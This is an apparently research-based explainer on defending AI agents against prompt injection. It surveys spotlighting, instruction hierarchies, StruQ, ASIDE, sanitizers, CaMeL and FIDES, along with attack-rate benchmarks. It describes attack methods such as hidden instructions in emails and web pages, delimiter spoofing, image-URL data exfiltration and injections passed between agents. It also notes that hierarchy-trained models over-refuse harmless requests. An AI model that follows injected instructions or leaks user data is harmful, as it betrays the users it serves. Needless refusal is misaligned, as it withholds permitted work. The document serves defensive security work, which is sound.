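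The claim that every useful filter has a bypass may still be true. Testers have eventually beaten nearly all the filters they have seriously attacked, which is much better evidence than Vassilev's theorem. NIST's advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. The agency recommends that developers search constantly for new bypasses, update their guardrails when they find one, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new bypasses too expensive for attackers.

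### What an impossibility proof says about cost

A proof that a bypass exists doesn't show how long it will take to find. Vassilev notes that his proof contains no recipe for attackers. If every useful filter has a bypass, then the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have one. Yet FAR.AI's testers easily found universal jailbreaks for Grok and found none for Sol.

Most encryption is also breakable in principle, since an attacker can try every key, but people rely on it because that would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptographers can count the keys, and they have spent decades looking for shortcuts. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a filter that judges meaning, so developers estimate how hard it is to bypass by paying people to try. That estimate can suddenly become wrong if someone thinks of a better attack.

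Rice's theorem applies to antivirus programs as much as to language model filters. Companies have long used antivirus programs despite this uncertainty, together with access controls and monitoring that limit the harm from whatever gets through. Glukhov and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models, with separate permissions for trusted and untrusted sources. A developer can sometimes prove that an agent will never take a certain action, because a program can check a permission exactly without judging what a text means.

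## Separating instructions from untrusted text inside the model

Databases have a protection against hostile input that doesn't depend on judging what the text means. Developers want a similar defence against prompt injection, called *input isolation*, that would separate untrusted text from instructions so that the model treats it only as data. Researchers have tried to achieve this by marking the untrusted text, training the model and changing how the model represents each word. These methods have made injections succeed much less often, but none provides the guarantee that databases have.

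### How a parameterised query works

Suppose the caterer's website lets cooks search her recipes by ingredient. A cook types "oats", and the program pastes the word into a command in SQL, the language most databases use:

`SELECT title FROM recipes WHERE ingredient = 'oats'`

The quotation marks show where the cook's text begins and ends. If a cook types "baker's yeast", the search fails with an error, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and reads the remaining letters as part of the command. In an SQL injection, the attacker puts valid SQL after the apostrophe, so the database runs it instead of returning an error.

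A parameterised query contains a placeholder instead:

`SELECT title FROM recipes WHERE ingredient = ?`

The database interprets this command and receives "baker's yeast" separately, as a value to compare with the ingredients in the table. The part of the database that interprets commands never reads the value, so nothing the cook types can become a command. The caterer doesn't need a list of dangerous words or a classifier that recognises attacks.

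Developers took a long time to adopt such protections. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites only after a decade of data leaks. He fears the same will happen to companies that add language models to their products.

### Why a language model has no placeholder

David C nevertheless considers the comparison with SQL dangerous, because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A model treats even a label around a candidate's CV as more text from which to predict the next token. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special privileges on an outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model.

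Databases and models also use data differently. A database only has to compare "baker's yeast" with other strings, but a model has to let the data shape its answer. If a cook asks the assistant to halve a recipe from a website, most of the page is instructions, such as "preheat the oven". The model needs these to write the new recipe, so it can't ignore every instruction on the page, but it has to ignore a hidden line that tells it to recommend a particular brand of flour.

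*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way, with no enforced separation. It compares them to ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory and need extra mechanisms to stop data from running as a program. A developer also needs to know how often attacks succeed, which depends on the method.

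### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest methods change only the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways for a developer to mark a document before the model reads it:

- *Delimiting* puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- *Datamarking* puts a symbol between all the words, so that "cream the butter" becomes "cream^the^butter".
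- *Encoding* rewrites the document in a code that capable models can read, such as base64, which represents any text with 64 characters.

The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This involves no training, so the developer can only hope the model will comply.

The Microsoft researchers wrote 1,000 documents with hidden instructions to reply with a single keyword. When asked for a summary with no defence in place, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instructions roughly 50% to 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text, though GPT-4 coped well.

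These are old models and simple attacks, but the researchers also considered how attackers would adapt. An attacker who knows the delimiter can write it into the document and appear to end the data early, just as an apostrophe ends the quoted text in SQL, so Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for every request, so that a leaked marker is of no use next time. Five characters chosen from a set of 30 give 30⁵, or 24.3 million, possible markers. A developer who encodes the text also has to choose the code carefully, because if it merely swaps letters, an attacker can submit gibberish that turns into a readable instruction when the system encodes it.

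Hines and colleagues couldn't explain why spotlighting works, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests one reason. Google's researchers inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email and found that this helped mainly by breaking the attack's key phrases into unfamiliar tokens. If so, the marker protects the model more by garbling the attack than by showing which text is data, and a phrase that survives the garbling could still work.

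Spotlighting did much worse in later tests. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that it lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo only from 57.7% to 41.7%. They describe the technique as delimiting, so the result may not apply to datamarking or encoding. Adaptive attacks have since beaten spotlighting almost every time.

### Training the model to rank its sources

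A developer can train the model to follow the rules instead of explaining them in each prompt. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this by ranking the developer's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then text from tools, such as search results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. If the caterer's system prompt sets up a recipe assistant, a cook may ask the assistant to answer in Spanish but may not turn it into a tax adviser.

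The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They made these conflicting examples harder by training another model to write injections that fooled the original model.

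The researchers used a simpler rule for text from tools, training the model to ignore every instruction in it. The model's resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training examples included no jailbreaks. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. Only describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked much less well than training the model to follow it.

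This training doesn't change the model's design, and the developer hopes the model will apply the ranking to attacks unlike its examples. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Developers still use the method, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a training dataset for current frontier models. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can still internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request.

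### Adding markers that an attacker can't write

*StruQ*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines marking with training. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes StruQ as putting instructions and data into separate channels and using a model trained to follow only the instruction channel. Reserved tokens mark the channels, and ordinary code removes those tokens from any untrusted text. This fixes the main weakness of delimiters, which is that an attacker can insert a false marker for the end of the data.

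StruQ trains the model to ignore all instructions in the data, whereas the instruction hierarchy lets it follow those that are consistent with higher-priority instructions. StruQ's rule is easier to state and suits a program that only summarises documents, but it's too strict for a general assistant.

*SecAlign* keeps the separate channels but trains the model on pairs of answers to a document containing an injection. In each pair, one answer does the user's task and the other follows the injected instruction. The training teaches the model to prefer the first and avoid the second.

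The code guarantees that the markers are genuine, but only training makes the model follow them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that attackers can still trick models trained this way, even without access to their inner workings. The adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign nearly always succeeded.

Another obstacle is access to the model. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on software that screens CVs, calls this kind of training the strongest evidence that separation can work, but notes that it requires the ability to train the model. The caterer rents her model, so she can use spotlighting but not StruQ or SecAlign.

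### Giving data its own embeddings

A model first replaces each token with an embedding (a row of numbers). The word "forward" normally gets the same numbers whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (x, y) into (−y, x), so an embedding of (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2).

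The rotation preserves the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, so "butter" and "margarine" remain as close as before. The model can therefore reuse what it has already learned about words, and the method adds nothing to store. The surrounding software determines which text is data, and an attacker cannot undo the rotation by writing something in an email.

The researchers then trained six open models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers. None of these examples contained an attack, so any improvement had to come from the new design. For comparison, they also trained the same models with two other methods. One used special tokens and a prompt to mark the data, and the other, an earlier method called *ISE*, added a learned set of numbers to the data embeddings.

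Separation was measured by placing an unrelated instruction among either the instructions or the data. A model scored high if it followed that instruction only when it was among the instructions. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over special tokens, with little effect on how useful the models were. On four sets of prompt injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. ISE barely helped. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly found that ISE mostly changes how readily a model refuses, not how well it chooses between conflicting instructions.

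A further experiment supports the researchers' explanation. When they switched injected text in an ASIDE-trained model back to ordinary instruction embeddings, the model followed the injections almost twice as often.

However, attacks can succeed even when the label is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the start of the model's processing, yet 41.3% of the injections in one test set succeeded, compared with 43.3% using special tokens. The information needed to ignore the injections was there, but training hadn't made the model use it reliably. Training against attacks might help, but Zverev and colleagues deliberately left it out.

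The models were small, and the tests used fixed attacks in single exchanges, where it's clear which text is data. The distinction is less clear in a long conversation with a general assistant, where the user may paste in a document and then ask the model to follow part of it. Newer work makes changes deeper inside the model. *Heads of Security* (2026), for instance, adds learned gates to attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token affects the others.

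### Cleaning text before the agent reads it

A company that can't change its model can put a second one in front of it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a version of this that requires no training. Their "Sanitizer" is a language model that rewrites whatever a tool returns and removes anything that looks like an injection. It also receives the user's task so it can keep the relevant information. If a cook asks for a scone recipe and the web page contains a line addressed to AI assistants, the agent should receive only the recipe.

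With GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer did very well on most of the standard tests:

| Test | Attack success rate, no defence | With the Sanitizer | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | With the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent (basic attacks) | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
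| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The paper's summary claims perfect security on all four, but its own figure of 16.3% contradicts this. The researchers blame the design of Agent Security Bench, which gives the agent the attacker's tools even if the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the undefended agent pick its own tools, the attack success rate fell to 9.25%. That is a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but it also makes the high rates it reports for undefended agents poor evidence of what a defence achieves.

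The researchers suspected that the other tests were also too easy, so they tried stronger attacks on the AgentDojo tasks involving the office chat program Slack. They began with a standard attack, then disguised the injections as trustworthy background information, and finally had a language model with information about the defence revise them over ten rounds. The Sanitizer stopped all the standard attacks, but by the end it had failed in 30% of cases. PromptArmor, another defence that uses a language model to find and delete injections, failed in 75.5% of cases, although the published success rate for attacks against it on AgentDojo was 0.47%.

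The Sanitizer makes attacks harder, but it is a language model reading untrusted text, so injections can fool it just as they can fool the agent it protects. Its main advantage is that it has fewer privileges than the agent, and an injection that fools it must still remain in the rewritten text and then fool the agent.

Cleaning can also remove something the user needs. The researchers examined nine AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer and found that missing information was the cause in two. In the other seven, the agent had the information it needed but made a mistake.

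### How often injections succeed now

The best current models resist most injections without an added cleaner. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often at least one of 15 attacks takes over an agent:

| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open) | 94.3% |

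iAfrica reports that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, and the Kimi figure is from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. If the attacks were independent and equally good, these results would mean that a single attack succeeds about 0.16% of the time against Argon and 17% against Nemotron. The tracker tests finished models, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from any one training method. It does show that a company running an open model on its own computers may start with far less protection, although it is also free to retrain the model with something like SecAlign or ASIDE.

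A determined attacker can try far more than fifteen attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The success rate with a hundred attempts was thus more than 13 times the rate with one. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

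Skilled people can break the better models too. Gray Swan ran a competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies, in which attackers had to take over an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts and broke all 13 models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt (full results in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

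Attackers are also adapting to the models' training. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that attackers now use long passages resembling computer code, which models treat as genuine instructions.

### Learned and enforced separation

All these methods combine something that ordinary code enforces with something that a model has only learned:

| Method | What code enforces | What depends on the model |
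|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | The database never interprets the value as a command | Nothing |
| Spotlighting | The untrusted text carries a mark | Taking the mark as a reason to ignore instructions |
| Instruction hierarchy | Each message carries the label of its source | Ranking the sources correctly |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Untrusted text can't contain the reserved tokens | Following only the instruction channel |
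| ASIDE | Data gets rotated embeddings | Ignoring instructions that have been rotated |
| Tool-output cleaning | The agent reads only the cleaned text | Finding and removing the injection |

The code can label text reliably, but the label doesn't control what the model does with that text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the challenge as making labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative". Training has made labels fairly effective, as Argon's 2.3% shows. But if an attacker sent the tracker's 15 attacks to 10,000 agents like the one in that test, about 230 would do what he wanted. A database given a correctly parameterised query would never treat his text as a command, however many times he tried.

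Even perfect separation would not protect an agent from false data, just as parameterised queries don't protect a database from it. Suppose a web page wrongly lists a biscuit as free of peanuts. An agent that obeys no instruction on the page can still order the biscuit for a customer with a peanut allergy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that false data can end up in the details of an action the user requested. The caterer therefore needs ordinary code to limit which orders the agent can place, however well the agent's model separates instructions from data.

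## Restricting what a deceived agent can do

Suppose a prompt injection has fooled the caterer's ordering agent into trying to buy 400 jars of peanut butter from a stranger's website. Whether the purchase goes through depends on what the rest of the system allows. Some structural defences take permissions away from the agent, while others let it keep them but control which data can influence each action.

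### Least privilege

Security engineers have long followed the rule of *least privilege*, which is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. The caterer could give her agent an ordering account that is limited to items on a peanut-free list, three approved suppliers and £200 a day. The ordering software checks every order against these limits, so an attacker who takes over the agent for a day can waste up to £200 on approved ingredients, but he can't buy peanuts or pay himself.

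Giving the agent the caterer's own login would be easier, but the agent could then do everything she can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take. Security teams also have to check whom it is acting for and whether the task is permitted.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a stricter arrangement for agents that run commands on a computer. One component plans an action, another checks it against a policy, a third carries it out, and a fourth audits the process. In 313 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% when the agent acted directly to 7.7% with the whole system. The final layer, an operating-system sandbox (a closed-off environment for running the commands), cut the rate from 30.8% to 7.7%. The system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate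 actions. Running the tests exposed four programming mistakes that a review of the design had missed.

Permissions that seem harmless can be dangerous in combination. Even if an assistant can only search for files and move them, an injection could make it search for confidential files and copy them to a public network drive, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

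### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A prompt injection in the untrusted content can make the agent send the private data to the attacker. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

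Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness, including assistants from Microsoft, Google and GitHub. The vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. But users who connect their own tools to an agent can recreate the combination without noticing, and no vendor can fix that for them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

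- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as sending messages. An assistant that can read strangers' emails and delete messages, but can't send anything, doesn't have the full trifecta. Under Meta's rule it still needs supervision, because an injection could make it delete an important email.

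Now suppose the caterer has an email assistant. It reads messages from anyone, her mailbox contains customers' addresses and allergies, and it can send replies. That breaks both rules, and a stranger could email it an instruction to forward every customer's details. She can remove any of the three properties:

| What she removes | How | What she loses | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
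| Untrusted input | The assistant reads only emails from approved senders | Help with enquiries from new customers | Write from an approved sender's hacked account |
| Private data | The assistant uses a separate mailbox with no customer records | Replies that take account of past orders and allergies | Make it send spam in her company's name |
| Free communication | It can write only to approved recipients, or she approves each draft | Quick replies to everyone else | Put false information in a summary or draft |

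The third option probably suits the caterer best, since most of her new business arrives by email and she can read a draft in a few seconds. It is easy to get wrong, though, because she has to restrict links and images as well as messages. Willison explained in 2023 that an assistant can leak data without sending an email, by displaying an image whose web address contains the stolen text. When her computer requests the image, the attacker can read the text in his server's records.

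Her choice of approved recipients matters too. If she approves everyone in her company and no one else, the assistant can't send customer data directly to an outsider. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injection could still make the assistant email a colleague and ask them to approve something risky or ignore a warning.

An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injection it picked up online may still affect it, but it can't send out what it finds, provided the switch can't be reversed.

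Meta presents its Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, and each covers different failures. An agent that satisfies the rule can still give its user false information or make a serious mistake of its own.

### Planning with one model and reading with another

Both rules treat the agent as a single unit, which has a permission or doesn't. *Privilege separation* divides the agent so that the part reading untrusted text can't take sensitive actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed doing this with two models and a piece of ordinary software:

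- The *privileged model* takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools.
- The *controller*, which is ordinary code, runs the tools and passes information between the models.

If the caterer asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model directs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as `$VAR1` and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`, which the privileged model directs it to display to the caterer. If the email contains the instruction "delete all her messages", only the quarantined model receives it, and that model cannot delete anything.

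The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model if it can check that the answer is one of a few fixed categories, such as "order" or "complaint". An attacker could get an email misclassified but couldn't send the privileged model an instruction.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that shows untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The quarantined model can also write text that deceives the user. For example, a summary could include an instruction for the caterer to paste a block of scrambled text into a website, without mentioning that the text contains her private emails.

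### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current kinds of language model. They suggest building more limited agents instead. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to work towards this, including Willison's:

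| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Anything not on the list, and any reasoning about results | Nothing by planting text in the data, since the model never reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Tasks in which one result determines the next action | Change the details of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
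| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents | Get his own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model plans and another reads | Simplicity, and plans that depend on the full text | Falsify the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any of it runs | Tasks it can't fully plan in advance | Change the data that the program handles |
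| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on how the user phrased the request | Influence the step that comes before the removal |

The last pattern is mainly for attacks in the user's own message. The others are mainly for injections in documents and tool results.

How much a pattern reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the job. Suppose the caterer asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to her accountant. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at worst get itself included in the email, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake invoice. The agent remains almost as useful to her as it would be without the restriction. The action selector would be much less useful for this job, because someone would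 have to write a fixed command that recognises invoices, which is the task she wanted a model to do.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant loses little usefulness by planning in advance, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. However, a stranger's text can still change the details of those actions. If a user asks for a reply to an email and the assistant plans to search for information and then respond, a hidden instruction in that email could make it look up extra confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, without departing from the plan.

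### How CaMeL handles one request

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described CaMeL, which uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, considered it the first credible defence against prompt injection that didn't rely on more AI to catch attacks.

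Suppose the caterer tells the agent to send a client the document he asked for at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and the client's address are in the meeting notes. A planning model turns her request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last client meeting")
title = ask_reader("Which document did he want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is his email address?", notes)
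document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The planner writes the program from the caterer's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It never sees the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It stores the notes with a tag recording that they came from a source other people can edit.
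3. A second model with no tools reads the notes and returns the document's name and the address. The interpreter gives both answers the notes' tag, because it derived them from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it with a list of the people allowed to read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. Here the policy says that the recipient must be one of the caterer's known contacts and must be allowed to read the document.

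Now suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that gives their own address as the client's new one. The first two steps run as before. In step 3, the injection fools the second model, which returns the attacker's address. In step 5, the interpreter finds that this address is not a known contact, so it blocks the email or asks the caterer to approve it.

A system using only the dual-model pattern would have sent the document. Its planner would have chosen the right action without seeing the address, and nothing would have checked where the address came from. Debenedetti and colleagues used a very similar example to show this flaw in Willison's design.

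The attacker could instead change the document's name, so that the agent fetches a list of staff salaries and sends it to the real client. The address would pass the first part of the policy, but the rule about readers would also stop this attack at step 5, because the client isn't on the list of people allowed to read the salaries.

CaMeL's planner needs to be more capable than its second model, because writing a program is harder than extracting an address. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the second model could therefore be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company providing the planner would then see the caterer's request but not her notes.

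### What the guarantee covers

The strongest guarantee one could want is *non-interference*, which means that changing untrusted text can't change which protected actions occur. If A(u, d) is the list of protected actions an agent takes when the user's request is u and the untrusted text is d, non-interference requires

A(u, d) = A(u, d′)

for every pair of texts d and d′. An injection is just a change from d to d′, so it could have no effect on those actions, however cleverly someone worded it.

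The caterer's request can't meet this standard if the protected action includes the recipient. The correct address is in the notes, so a change in the notes has to change where the email goes. Even if the protected action includes only whether an email goes out, the attacker can stop the email by inserting an address that the policy blocks.

CaMeL guarantees a weaker property, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls *control-flow integrity*. The agent can only follow paths in the program that the planner wrote from trusted information. Untrusted text may determine which of those paths it takes, but can't add a new one. If the program sends a menu when the client wants lunch and a price list when he wants dinner, false notes can make the agent send the wrong one, but not forward the whole mailbox, because no line of the program does that. If a program has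 no such branches, changing the untrusted text can't make the agent attempt a different series of actions. This is non-interference for the choice of actions but not for their details, which the policies have to protect.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft reached a similar compromise for their system, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They consider full non-interference for secrets too restrictive, because once an agent had read anything confidential, it would essentially have to stop using any tool whose effects an outsider could see. They prove a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*, which prevents the agent from copying secret data directly to where an attacker can read it. The attacker could still infer something from the order in which the agent uses its tools.

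### FIDES and the cost in usefulness

FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a recipe and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a document that combines them. One basic policy allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it was based entirely on trusted data. The other allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

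FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in that its planner works one step at a time instead of having to write the whole plan in advance. The system hides untrusted results behind variable names. The planner can read a variable's contents if necessary, but from then on the system treats all its decisions as untrusted and blocks actions that require trust. The planner can also ask a model without tools a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a request for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries one *bit* of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a company may choose to let the planner act on it, although an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

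Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals. They also tested a basic agent with the same policy checks but no hidden variables:

| | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
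| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The task figures are for tests without attacks. Averaged over the four groups, completion fell from 84% to 50%, a large loss in exchange for stopping every injection. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

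Much of the rest comes from tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads. Given the task "Pay the bill in this file", for example, the agent can't know whom to pay until it opens the file, and after that the policy won't let it pay anyone. Such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office group and 10% of its travel group, but about 43% of the banking and Slack groups. The caterer would therefore lose little by using FIDES to send out a schedule, but a lot by using it to pay bills.

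The zero should also be read with caution, because Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. A real company has to decide what to trust without knowing where the next attack will come from. The researchers also excluded a few attacks that the benchmark had counted as successes, including some that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Without policy checks, FIDES let through 21 injections, about as many as a much simpler defence that removes unneeded tools before the agent starts work. The policies blocked the attacks, while hiding the text helped the agent do more under strict policies.

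CaMeL similarly reduces task completion. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite the papers on both systems and report that this type of defence lowers task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and found that injections succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% when every agent ran CaMeL, even with the data policies switched off.

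### Fewer approvals and plans that can change

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, argue that comparisons like the one above are unfair to structural defences. The undefended agent gets credit for every task it completes, but a careful company would have a person approve each payment it makes. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent can complete without any approvals if it has to ask for approval of every action it can't show to be safe.

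The order reverses on this measure. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asks for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without needing any, FIDES completed 50.1%, and a new system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia adds to FIDES a planner with access to the policies, so it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over all the completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

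Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once rather than each job separately. This saves time but makes that single decision much more important, because a user who skims the email and misses an eleventh job authorises that job as well.

On a separate set of attacks against web agents, Prudentia blocked every injection, needed no approvals, and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent, often more. The injected instructions sometimes diverted the undefended agent from its task. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to base its plan on what a stranger had written.

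*Conflux* (2026) instead lets untrusted text influence the agent's plan but limits what the resulting action may do. In its example, Ava and Ben have both influenced the action once the agent has processed a report, so the system allows the action only if both have permission to take it. This prevents people from using someone else's agent to do what they couldn't do themselves. If the caterer's assistant worked this way, an email from her deputy could lead it to order flour, because the deputy may order flour too, but an email from a stranger could not. The guarantee covers only safety, not whether the agent finishes its task.

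### Checking the plan, and passing it between agents

CaMeL checks each action just before taking it, so a bad plan may fail only after most of the work is done. It also can't easily express rules about the plan as a whole. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before anything runs. The system maps every path the planner's program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. The caterer could require an allergen check before every order. If the system finds a path that breaks this rule, it describes the problem to the planner, which tries to write a better program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

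Another problem arises when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without data policies. The coordinator was asked to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. It asked a database agent for the records, had a quarantined model summarise them, and passed the summary to a third agent to send. The researchers had put an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

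The first two agents followed their original plans, as CaMeL guarantees. But the third agent treated the coordinator as its user, and the coordinator's instructions included the summary. Its planner therefore took the injected line as a trusted request and added an email to the outsider to its plan. Each agent followed its own rules, but the text lost its untrusted label when it passed between agents.

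The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. It reduced the benchmark's overall attack success rate only from 0.2% to 0.0%, but it closes a gap that an attacker could deliberately target. It made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest with the strongest models. Companies that already run CaMeL or something similar on each agent should check whether the labels stay attached when one agent calls another.

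### What can still go wrong

Like trained separation, these systems can't ensure that untrusted text is true. An injection can still make the quarantined model return a false or empty summary, which the planner will pass on without reading. The caterer could require allergy information to come only from a trusted database, but she would have to anticipate the need for that rule.

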